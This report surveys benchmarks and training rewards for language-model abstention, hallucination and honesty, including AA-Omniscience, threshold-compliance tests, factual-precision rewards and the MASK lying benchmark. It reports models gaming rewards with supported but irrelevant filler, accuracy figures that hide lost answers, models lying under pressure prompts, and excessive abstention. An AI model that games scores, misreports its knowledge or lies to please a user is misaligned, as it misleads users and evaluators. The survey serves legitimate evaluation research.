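They describe the experiment as stylized, and it is not a controlled comparison of the four models, which ran on default settings at different costs. They also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use. With suitable penalties, such a test could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. Their three grades do not include a category for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912".

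### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Overall scores run from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, also titled *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero.

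Version 1.1 followed in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions. The firm dropped the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Besides this net score, the benchmark reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, which is

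wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

The denominator counts every question the model did not get right, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of its answers that are wrong.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in December 2026, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% at its highest setting. These figures imply that about 12% of its responses were wrong and that it abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of responses that were wrong among those that were not fully correct, must then be about 12/21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest, at 8%. Another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the older *AA-Omniscience* in September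 2026, at 1%.

A weak model can get a low rate by rarely answering. The table compares the leader with an invented small model and with a program that never answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Small model that rarely answers (invented) | 5% | 3% | 92% | 2 | 3% |
| Program that never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

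The small model answers 3% of the questions wrongly, but its hallucination rate is calculated over 95% of them. The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 is calculated over only 21%, presumably the hardest ones. The hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy.

A low hallucination rate can still matter if the penalty for errors is high. With a penalty of 3 and the same answers, Claude Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to 43. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% would then score higher even if it answered only half of the questions correctly.

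The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the firm's overall ranking, combines nine evaluations. AA-Omniscience contributes 15% of the total, based on two measures instead of the net score: 10% for accuracy and 5% for 1 minus the hallucination rate. A program that never answered would get 5 of these 15 points. A model that answered every question would need to get more than half of them right to do better.

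However, the formula can lower a very accurate model's score when the model replaces abstentions with right answers. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 7.9 points for accuracy and about 2.14 for its hallucination rate, or 10.04 in total. If it correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines, it would have 80% right and 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, and its total would fall to 8.0 + 2.0, or 10.00. The net score doesn't have this problem, because each extra right answer raises it.

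### Do models follow a stated rule?

A model that follows a stated rule should abstain more as the break-even confidence t rises. If its beliefs about an answer stay the same, it should also never answer a question at a high t that it declined at a lower one. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the independent researcher Dongsun Moon (2026) tested this on 12 small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from four families at three stages of training each. Moon asked them 500 short factual questions with different instructions, and the table gives their average abstention rates.

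| Instructions | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With a line allowing only an answer or "I abstain" | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

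The form of the prompt affected abstention much more than the threshold did. At t = 75%, a request for brevity lowered abstention to 9%. A sentence that permitted abstaining, without any threshold, raised it to 55%. On average, the models also abstained at a lower t but answered at a higher one on 13.5% of the questions.

Abstention had little room to rise from 93%. But Moon also tested eight other open models, and with the extra line, four of them abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions. Raising t increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

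The constant rate might also be reasonable if the models assigned nearly all their answers less than a 50% chance of being right. When they had to answer, they were right on between 35% and 61% of the questions, depending on the model. Moon then asked each model whether its answer was true, adjusted the confidence scores using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold outside the model. At t = 50%, this method answered 46% of the questions, compared with 7% when the models were given the "I abstain" line, and 71% of its answers were right. The models' confidence scores therefore helped identify which answers were right, but the models did not use that information well when deciding whether to abstain.

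An external threshold is only a partial solution because it depends on the questions used for the adjustment. When Moon adjusted the scores on the TriviaQA dataset and applied the adjustment to the PopQA dataset, the method did worse at t = 75% than never answering.

In another test, Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was right, so they only had to compare it with t. They averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring t) to 1 (following it exactly). So the models have some difficulty beyond estimating how likely they are to be right.

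The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study did abstain more as t rose. They are among the strongest models of their time and reason before answering, which may explain the difference. But they still answered too often when the penalty was high.

### Rewards, penalties and permission to abstain

Results for GPT-5 mini fall in between. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt that asks a model to state its confidence, lists the points for each outcome, and adds five principles about truthfulness and humility. A right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining +0.4, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%. After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess to see what it would have answered.

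Compared with no special instructions, this prompt reduced the share of PopQA questions that GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 56%, and the error rate among its answers from 53% to 36%. The abstentions were reasonably well chosen, since the model abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and answered 81% of those it would have got right.

Simply telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain worked less well. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of its right answers, while Llama 3 8B answered 0.2% of the questions.

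Zong and colleagues then tried extreme scores, using GPT-5 mini and a prompt without the five principles. The break-even confidence in the table follows from the general formula.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Break-even confidence | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
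| +1 | −1 | +40 | None: always abstain | 78% | 68% |

A model that maximized its expected score would answer almost everything in the second row, very little in the third and nothing in the fourth. GPT-5 mini adjusted in the right direction in the second and fourth rows, but making the penalty a hundred times larger had no visible effect.

Moon's results seem to conflict with the last row, because Moon found that raising t, the reward for abstaining in Kalai and colleagues' wording, had little effect. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstaining at all may matter more than how large the reward is. Moon also made a much smaller change, less than doubling the reward, while Zong and colleagues multiplied it by 100.

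### Training models to abstain

Training may work better than instructions alone. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches using Qwen3-14B, an open model. A right answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong answer lost t and an abstention earned 0, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right was above t. The first approach used reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several responses to each question and learns to favor those that earn more points. The second left the model unchanged and trained a copy of it to estimate how likely each answer was to be right and withhold those below the threshold t.

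The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. The training questions came from TriviaQA, and NQ-Open was used to test whether the methods work on a different dataset. The reinforcement-learning row shows the version with the best average score of the four tested.

| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Wrong among answers | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
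| Filter using the original model's adjusted confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The selector did best on TriviaQA, where it answered more questions than the filter and made a smaller share of errors. The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker. Terven and colleagues compared versions of it to see which design choices helped, but the results varied too much between training runs to show any clear differences.

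They point out a difficulty with this kind of training, which compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same question. If all the sampled responses are answers, raising the threshold t lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison cancels the change. The model can learn about the threshold only from questions on which it sometimes abstains.

On NQ-Open, even the selector did slightly worse than never answering. Part of the shortfall comes from the grading, which accepted only exact matches with the key. A reviewer checked 150 responses from both datasets and accepted 40 that the grading had marked wrong. The sample was not representative, so these numbers don't give an overall error rate. With the corrected grades, the selector's score on NQ-Open was −0.004, too close to zero to show whether answering helped.

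Moon also trained a version of OLMo 3 on examples that stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At an unfamiliar threshold of 30%, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% when the prompt also asked for a reply of only a few words. A version trained with four thresholds instead of two did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, although the request for brevity still undid its caution.

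### Objections to penalizing errors

One objection is that a program that never answers can rank first. This happened in Ravikumar's rescoring of SimpleQA, and the ranking is correct if the penalties match the actual harm from errors, because every model there would have done more harm than good. But such a result doesn't show which model knows more. Ravikumar proposes publishing scores at many thresholds, together with abstention rates. A model scores higher than a program that never answers whenever the accuracy of the answers it gives is above the threshold t. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini did so at any threshold below 43%, and o4-mini at any threshold below 21%.

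A model that abstains also misses some questions it would have answered correctly, and a score of 0 for abstaining does not show this. When the prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 to always guess, its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 37% to 46%. Someone who can easily check answers may accept many more wrong ones to get those extra right ones. Artificial Analysis accepts this for some tasks, such as programming, where an attempt that may fail can still be useful. In such cases, a penalty of 0 for wrong answers is sensible, and the only objection to accuracy is that it should not be the sole score.

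A more serious problem for open rubrics is that people don't state a penalty in real use. Someone who asks about a drug dose doesn't add that a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good. A model could do well on a test that includes this information and still fail to recognize the danger in an ordinary conversation. Open rubrics test whether a model can adjust its caution when told to, which is useful but doesn't show that it will be cautious when it should. Moon also found that a small change in wording can affect the score more than the stated penalty does.

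Penalties may also affect some groups more than others. A model that knows less about medicine in Swahili than in English should abstain more in Swahili, and the scoring rule will reward this. Swahili speakers then get fewer answers, which an overall score doesn't reveal. Ravikumar recommends reporting abstention rates by language and group, along with the accuracy of attempted answers on questions of similar difficulty. If a model abstains more for one group even though its attempted answers for that group are just as accurate, the extra caution is not justified.

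Finally, changing the benchmarks may be unnecessary. Ravikumar acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have improved abstention through training while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. But progress has not been steady. Ravikumar cites AbstentionBench's finding that reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. Observation 1 proves that scoring by accuracy gives developers no reason to teach abstention, but they may have other reasons, such as customers who dislike being misled.

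## How does the treatment of unverified claims change the reward for abstaining?

A model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t = L/(1 + L), but this break-even rule assumes a complete answer key. If the key has gaps, the benchmark may not reward a true answer or penalize a false one. How confident a model must be for answering to score better on average than abstaining then depends on how the benchmark scores unverified answers.

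### The break-even confidence with an incomplete reference

The derivation below is original to this report. Suppose an answer is true with probability p. As before, v is the chance that the reference confirms a true answer, and w is the chance that it contradicts a false one. A confirmed answer earns 1 point, a contradicted answer loses L points, and an abstention earns 0. An answer has four possible outcomes.

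| Outcome | Probability | Score if unverified answers count as wrong | Score if unverified answers are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and confirmed | pv | 1 | 1 |
| True but unverified | p(1 − v) | −L | 0 |
| False and refuted | (1 − p)w | −L | −L |
| False but unverified | (1 − p)(1 − w) | −L | 0 |

If unverified answers count as wrong, the expected score is pv − L(1 − pv). This is above 0 when pv is greater than t, so answering pays only when

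p > t/v.

If unverified answers are dropped, the expected score is pv − L(1 − p)w, and answering pays when

p/(1 − p) > Lw/v.

For example, let L = 1, so that the break-even confidence with a complete reference is 50%. If the reference confirms 70% of true answers and contradicts 10% of false ones, the break-even confidence is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, when unverified answers count as wrong, and 12.5% when they are dropped. A model that is 60% sure should therefore abstain under the first rule and answer under the second. The table gives the break-even confidence for other references with L = 1.

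| Confirmation rate v | Refutation rate w | Unverified counts as wrong | Unverified is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 53% | 34% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 71% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 71% | 0% (always answer) |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | None (never answer) | 20% |

With no penalty for errors (L = 0), guessing pays under both rules whenever the answer has some chance of being true and confirmed.

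### Avoiding obscure subjects, or inventing facts about them

Counting unverified answers as wrong discourages a careful model from answering questions about poorly documented subjects. If v is no higher than t, the model should abstain even at full confidence. This happens when the reference confirms 50% or fewer of the true answers on a subject if L = 1, and 90% or fewer if L = 9. With a severe penalty, the reference must therefore be nearly complete for the model to have a reason to answer.

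Dropping unverified answers has the opposite effect. With w = 0.1 and L = 1, a false answer loses only 0.1 points on average, and nothing if no source could contradict it.

Dropping unverified claims leaves the break-even confidence unchanged only when v, the share of true claims that the reference confirms, equals w, the share of false claims that it contradicts. This can happen with questions that have a single answer. If a reference gives someone's birthplace, it confirms the right town and contradicts every other, and if it doesn't, it does neither. Both rates then equal the share of people whose birthplace the reference gives. For other claims, such as those about prizes, w is probably lower than v.

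A benchmark designed to drop unverified claims can also count some of them as wrong by accident. Saeed and Razniewski warn that a judge without their rule about missing evidence labels too many claims false.

If the designers knew that v = 0.7 and w = 0.1, they could restore the 50% threshold either by raising the penalty for refuted answers from 1 to 7 or by deducting half a point for each unverified answer. The deduction is half a point because, at 50% confidence, three-quarters of the unverified answers are false, so they would average 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 with a complete reference. But v and w differ between subjects, and estimating w requires finding false claims that no source contradicts.

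### Why a calibrated model can look overconfident

When unverified answers count as wrong, a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident by p(1 − v), where p is its confidence and v is the share of correct answers that the reference confirms. The gap therefore grows with confidence. With v = 0.7, it is 15 percentage points at 50% confidence and 27 points at 90%, where the reference confirms only 63% of the answers.

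Dropping unverified answers can make the same model look underconfident. With w = 0.1, the reference confirms 63 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence and contradicts one, so accuracy among the settled answers is about 98%.

The knowledge-graph models that Safavi and colleagues tested were overconfident even when people judged their predictions, so missing facts do not explain all apparent overconfidence.

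### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation treats v and w as the same for every answer. But models learn from much of the same public text that references draw on, so the facts a model is most confident about are probably better documented than average. If so, counting unverified answers as wrong penalizes confident answers less than the calculation suggests.

It also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. A judge that fails to recognize a correct answer lowers v just as a missing fact does, and one that accepts false answers raises the expected reward for guessing under both rules.

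A model taking a test rarely has access to v or w, so it can't calculate the adjusted threshold. The incentive matters more in training, where a model that repeatedly loses points on a subject can learn to avoid that subject without estimating how complete the reference is.

The usual theory does not account for unverified answers. Kalai and colleagues divide plausible responses into valid ones and errors. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, likewise assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers. These proofs are sound if the answer key is complete, but with an incomplete key they apply to the chance of being marked right, which is pv if unverified answers count as wrong.

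### Training on right, wrong and "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on scores like these, using reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an incorrect answer. They graded answers against a benchmark's key, so an answer outside the key counted as wrong. They trained on the CRAG benchmark and tested on CRAG and three others. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, with and without retrieved documents.

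| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No documents, after training | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents, after training | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, the whole improvement came from abstaining. With documents, the model also gave more right answers, perhaps because it had learned to use them better. A second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, made far fewer errors after training but gave slightly fewer right answers in both settings.

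Changing the reward also changed how often the models abstained. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining correspond to break-even confidences of 25%, 50% and 75%. After training with these rewards, Llama abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the CRAG questions, respectively. Llama almost stopped abstaining when the reward didn't distinguish abstentions from errors.

Another experiment fits the prediction about low confirmation rates. Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a simple rule-based program. The trained model got 3.6% of the questions wrong and almost none right, so it must have abstained on about 96%. A model trained with the original grader got 56.6% right. A rule-based grader probably rejects many correct answers because of their wording. If it accepts at most half of the true answers, v is at most 0.5, and a model facing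 a penalty of 1 should never answer. The experiment did not measure v, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Missing entries in the answer key could have the same effect on particular subjects. Wei, Yang and colleagues rescored the results with three judges and found similar gains with each, but changing the judge can't reveal true answers that are missing from the key.

### Training on factual precision

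For long answers, the reward is often factual precision, with unverified claims counted in the denominator. The confidence at which adding a claim breaks even then depends on the rest of the answer. If a biography has ten claims and the evidence supports seven, an extra claim raises the expected precision only if pv is above 0.7, where p is the chance that the claim is true and v is the chance that the evidence supports it if it is true. If v is 0.7, even a claim that is certainly true doesn't raise the expected precision.

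This should encourage a model to remove true claims that are hard to confirm or to replace them with well-documented ones. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested a reward of this type on Llama 3.1 8B. They labelled claims with VeriScore, so unverified claims counted as unsupported. The reward was S/(T + 1), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The last column gives the win rate against the original model's answers, as judged by a language model, so 50% means no overall preference.

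| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone can lead to shorter answers, but here the number of supported claims rose. Adding 1 to the denominator slightly favors longer answers. Fine-tuning the model on its own most precise answers did reduce the number of supported claims, from 23.5 to 17.5.

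The precision-only reward did not penalize irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed facts about immigration law. Such facts are easy to confirm, so they raise precision without answering the question. The extra supported claims are therefore weak evidence that the model recalled more about the subjects of the questions. The study also doesn't show how many of the unsupported claims that disappeared were true.

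Adding a reward for relevance kept most of the gain in precision and made the answers slightly more popular than the original model's. But this reward doesn't restore true claims that the search can't confirm, because those claims still lower precision.

### An attempt to reproduce the gains

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five training methods, including Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and compared the resulting models on the same tests. None improved substantially on the original model. The statistically significant improvements were a gain of 0.017 in one F1 score and higher precision from a method that gave one-word answers.

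The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues is weaker evidence against *Learning to Reason for Factuality* than it may seem, because it used about a tenth as many training steps as the original study and updated only a small set of added weights. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9% in the reproduction and from 25.9% to 47.1% in the original study. Amatya and colleagues say they tested only the smaller training budget.

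The analysis shows more clearly what the rewards encourage. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model said it had no information about him, then explained how garden designers work. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factual precision. About 36% of the biographies produced with this method contained supported but irrelevant claims. The other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher rates, so the short training run may not have caused the problem.

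Two other methods show how brevity and abstention can look like knowledge:

- **FAITH** had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model. Its training answers were very short, and the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. It contained only 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12.
- **KnowRL** gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for abstaining, so answering pays above 67% confidence. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released model's reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But it had declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its right answers had fallen from nine to two. The reported accuracy counts only attempted questions.

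Abstaining was still sensible for KnowRL. With a penalty of 1 for each error, its total score on the 500 questions would have risen from −431 to −31. The model had gained no knowledge, which the accuracy figure obscures. An incomplete key would make this reward favor abstaining even more. If the key confirmed only 70% of true answers, the break-even confidence would rise from 67% to 95%.

Amatya and colleagues also provide rare evidence on the confirmation rate, v. They checked the same biography claims first by web search and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia did. If the web-supported claims are true, v for the Wikipedia articles is at most about 0.4. With a penalty of 1, a model scored against those articles should never make such claims,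 however sure it is. Changing the source also changed how the methods ranked.

Errors in judging claims lower v further. Two of the researchers separately reviewed 300 claims along with the evidence VeriScore had found. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Many claims therefore count as unsupported even though the evidence supports them.

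### Training on stated confidence

Rewards for calibration have a similar problem. Tan and colleagues trained models to give an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, using answer keys for mathematics problems and questions about supplied documents. One reward, Brier-1, gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. A model maximizes its expected reward by setting c to its actual chance of being marked right.

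An answer that is true with probability p is marked correct with probability pv, where v is the share of true answers that the key confirms. If v is 70%, a model that is right 90% of the time would learn to state 63% confidence, and would then look perfectly calibrated on any test with the same gaps in its key. The model would still have no reason to abstain, because the expected reward for answering is (pv)², which is never negative.

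Brier-2 changes this by doubling the part of the reward that depends on confidence. The best expected reward for a real attempt is then below zero when the chance of being marked right is under 50%. The model does better by replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which counts as a wrong answer but scores zero. With v = 0.7, "Unknown" is the better reply whenever the model is less than 71% likely to be right, the same threshold as for a penalty of 1.

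Tan and colleagues observed this behavior in Qwen 2.5 3B. They removed some source documents from a question set to make it harder, and compared the two Brier rewards with a reward for accuracy alone.

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 9.6% |

Brier-2 cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy questions but by more than half on the hard ones, which suggests that the model abstained selectively. When all the documents were present, accuracy on the same questions hardly changed.

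Training on Brier-1 also gave much better calibration than training on accuracy, which left the model overconfident. But the researchers measured calibration against answer keys, so the results can't show whether the model learned to predict how often its answers are correct or how often they match the key. The researchers acknowledge that grading errors may affect the confidence a model learns to state, but they did not test by how much.

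### Rewarding answers that nothing contradicts

Most of these studies count unverified answers as wrong, but *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives a response a reward of 0 only if retrieved web pages contradict some part of it, and 1 otherwise. A response with unverified claims therefore earns 1 if nothing in it is contradicted, and so does "I don't know".

Under this reward, answering never has a higher expected reward than abstaining. A short answer earns 1 − (1 − p)w on average, while an abstention always earns 1. A separate penalty for moving too far from the model's original behavior keeps it answering. When this penalty was too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative replies.

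The derivation suggests that such a reward should do little to discourage invented claims that can't be checked. Yet after training, Qwen3 8B's biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, while the number of supported claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the claims it dropped were unsupported.

This result may arise because the reward covers the whole response, which makes a long list of false claims risky even when each one is unlikely to be caught. If a biography contains 20 false claims and the evidence has a 10% chance of contradicting each one, the chance that it contradicts none of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The researchers also discarded prompts for which they found fewer than three web pages, so the refutation rate was probably higher than it would be for obscure subjects.

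The gains on short questions came from abstention. The trained model declined 55% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had learned almost no new facts.

No study described here has varied only the treatment of unverified claims and then checked whether those claims were true. The closest is another experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues, who rewarded one model for the share of its claims that the evidence supported and another for the share that the evidence didn't contradict. Both models learned to add correct but less relevant statements. But the researchers counted every unsupported claim as an error when they scored the results, so the experiment can't show whether either reward led the model to invent more facts or to withhold more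 true ones.

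## Can honesty be scored without settling whether a claim is true?

A benchmark can test honesty by comparing what a model says with what it believes. Evaluators have to find out the model's belief, for example by asking the same question in a neutral setting, but they don't need to know whether the belief is true. Gaps in Wikipedia or in an answer key therefore don't affect the score. However, a model may have no stable belief about a question, or may reply without taking a position. The benchmark needs a rule for these cases, just as a truthfulness benchmark needs one for unverified claims.

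### Honest errors and dishonest truths

Donna Strickland was born in Guelph, but suppose a model believes she was born in Winnipeg. If it gives Winnipeg as her birthplace in a biography, the statement is false but honest. If a user who wants to promote Guelph asks for a list of scientists born there, and the model includes Strickland to please the user while still believing she was born in Winnipeg, the statement is true but dishonest.

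| Statement | Model's belief | Score with a complete reference | Closed-world score with Wikipedia in September 2018 | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Winnipeg | Winnipeg | Wrong | Wrong | Honest |
| Born in Guelph | Winnipeg | Right | Wrong | Lie |

The honesty column would look the same whatever Wikipedia contained.

### How MASK works

The best-known benchmark of this kind is MASK. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the receiver to accept as true. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with one value to fill in, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, or whether that rate was above 5%.

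The evaluators first show the model a human-written "pressure prompt" that gives it a reason to state a falsehood without directly ordering it to lie. The prompt may, for instance, ask the model to write a press statement or finish a draft that already contains a false claim. The designers avoided prompts that present new evidence, because the evidence might change the model's belief as well as its answer.

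The evaluators then ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, or the model answers that it doesn't know, the evaluators record "no belief". They skip this step in some scenarios because the prompt supplies the facts.

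Finally, another language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. A vague phrase such as "some people say" counts as taking no position. If the value the tested model gives under pressure differs from its belief, it has lied.

MASK includes correct answers but uses them only to measure accuracy, so a mistake in these answers would change a model's accuracy score but not its honesty score. Two language models supplied most of the answers, and a person searched Google when the two disagreed.

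Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, and the automated verdicts matched their labels 86.4% of the time. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier replies. Its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive replies. The published lying rates are therefore approximate, but the method seems to detect something close to lying.

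### Evasion and missing beliefs

MASK's honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all examples on which the model lies. Evasive replies and missing beliefs therefore count as much as honest replies. The table compares this score with two alternatives. One counts only honest replies as successes, and the other leaves out cases with no verdict. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates of honest replies and lies.

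| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Honesty score | Honest, leaving out evasive or no belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |

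Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the highest honesty score in the study but the lowest share of honest replies. Its beliefs were accurate on only 23% of the propositions, so it probably often had no belief to contradict. Counting only honest replies as successes would penalize it for ignorance. Leaving out replies that are neither honest nor dishonest gives a more moderate result, but then each model is scored on a different set of questions.

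In a LessWrong forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of the benchmark's creators defended the official score, arguing that a model that always evades should have a lying rate of 0%. The creator acknowledged in the same comment that MASK counts lies of omission as evasion, even though they can also manipulate what a user believes. A model that hides a product's defect by changing the subject would score as well as one that openly declines to answer.

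The rule also affects the study's main finding. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Larger models also answered the belief questions consistently more often, so they had more opportunities to lie. The negative correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues left out the examples without a belief, and also when they used a stricter test that ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a single lie as a failure. It disappeared when they made both changes. The evidence that larger models are no more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are less honest.

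Agreement between answers is also an imperfect sign of belief. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, independently each time. Three answers will all agree with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28%, and in about a quarter of those cases the agreed answer will be "no". The two indirect questions reduce this problem, but a model can also repeat a low-confidence guess every time.

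A model's stable beliefs are presumably rarest on poorly documented subjects, where references also have the most gaps. MASK provides little evidence about such subjects because it excludes debated questions and keeps only prompts whose false claim is clearly refutable. Although its honesty score doesn't need a reference, its questions come mostly from areas where a good one exists.

### The case for judging statements by their truth

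MASK treats the answer a model gives without pressure as its belief, so a model that told the same lie with and without pressure would count as honest. This is one reason to judge statements by their truth instead, as Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose in *Truthful AI* (2021). Outsiders may be unable to establish what an AI system believes or whether it intends to deceive, but they can often check whether what it said is true.

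Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognized as such. Applying this standard doesn't require proving what the system believed or intended. It also gives a developer no advantage for training a model to sincerely believe convenient falsehoods, such as that the developer's products are safe.

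When evaluators can't settle a claim, the standard depends on how likely the claim is to be false. A claim about an invented prize can violate the standard even though no source denies that the prize exists, because an evaluator can still judge the claim improbable. A well-founded claim about an obscure person doesn't violate it merely because Wikipedia lacks the fact. This standard suits plausibly false claims better than the closed-world or open-world assumption does.

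Evaluators must still estimate the probability that a claim is false and decide what level is unacceptable. If the limit were a 25% chance of being false, a flat statement with a 60% chance of being true would violate the standard, but evaluators who put that chance at 80% would find the same statement acceptable. Evaluators would also have to agree on what an AI system could feasibly have known.

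### The case for judging statements by belief

The best argument for the belief-based approach is that truth scores mix up knowledge and honesty. Ren and colleagues point out that a more capable model can look more honest on a truthfulness benchmark just because it knows more. GPT-4o's beliefs were accurate on 78.6% of MASK's propositions, yet it lied on 44.5% of the examples. A benchmark that asked only neutral questions would have measured its accuracy without detecting the lies.

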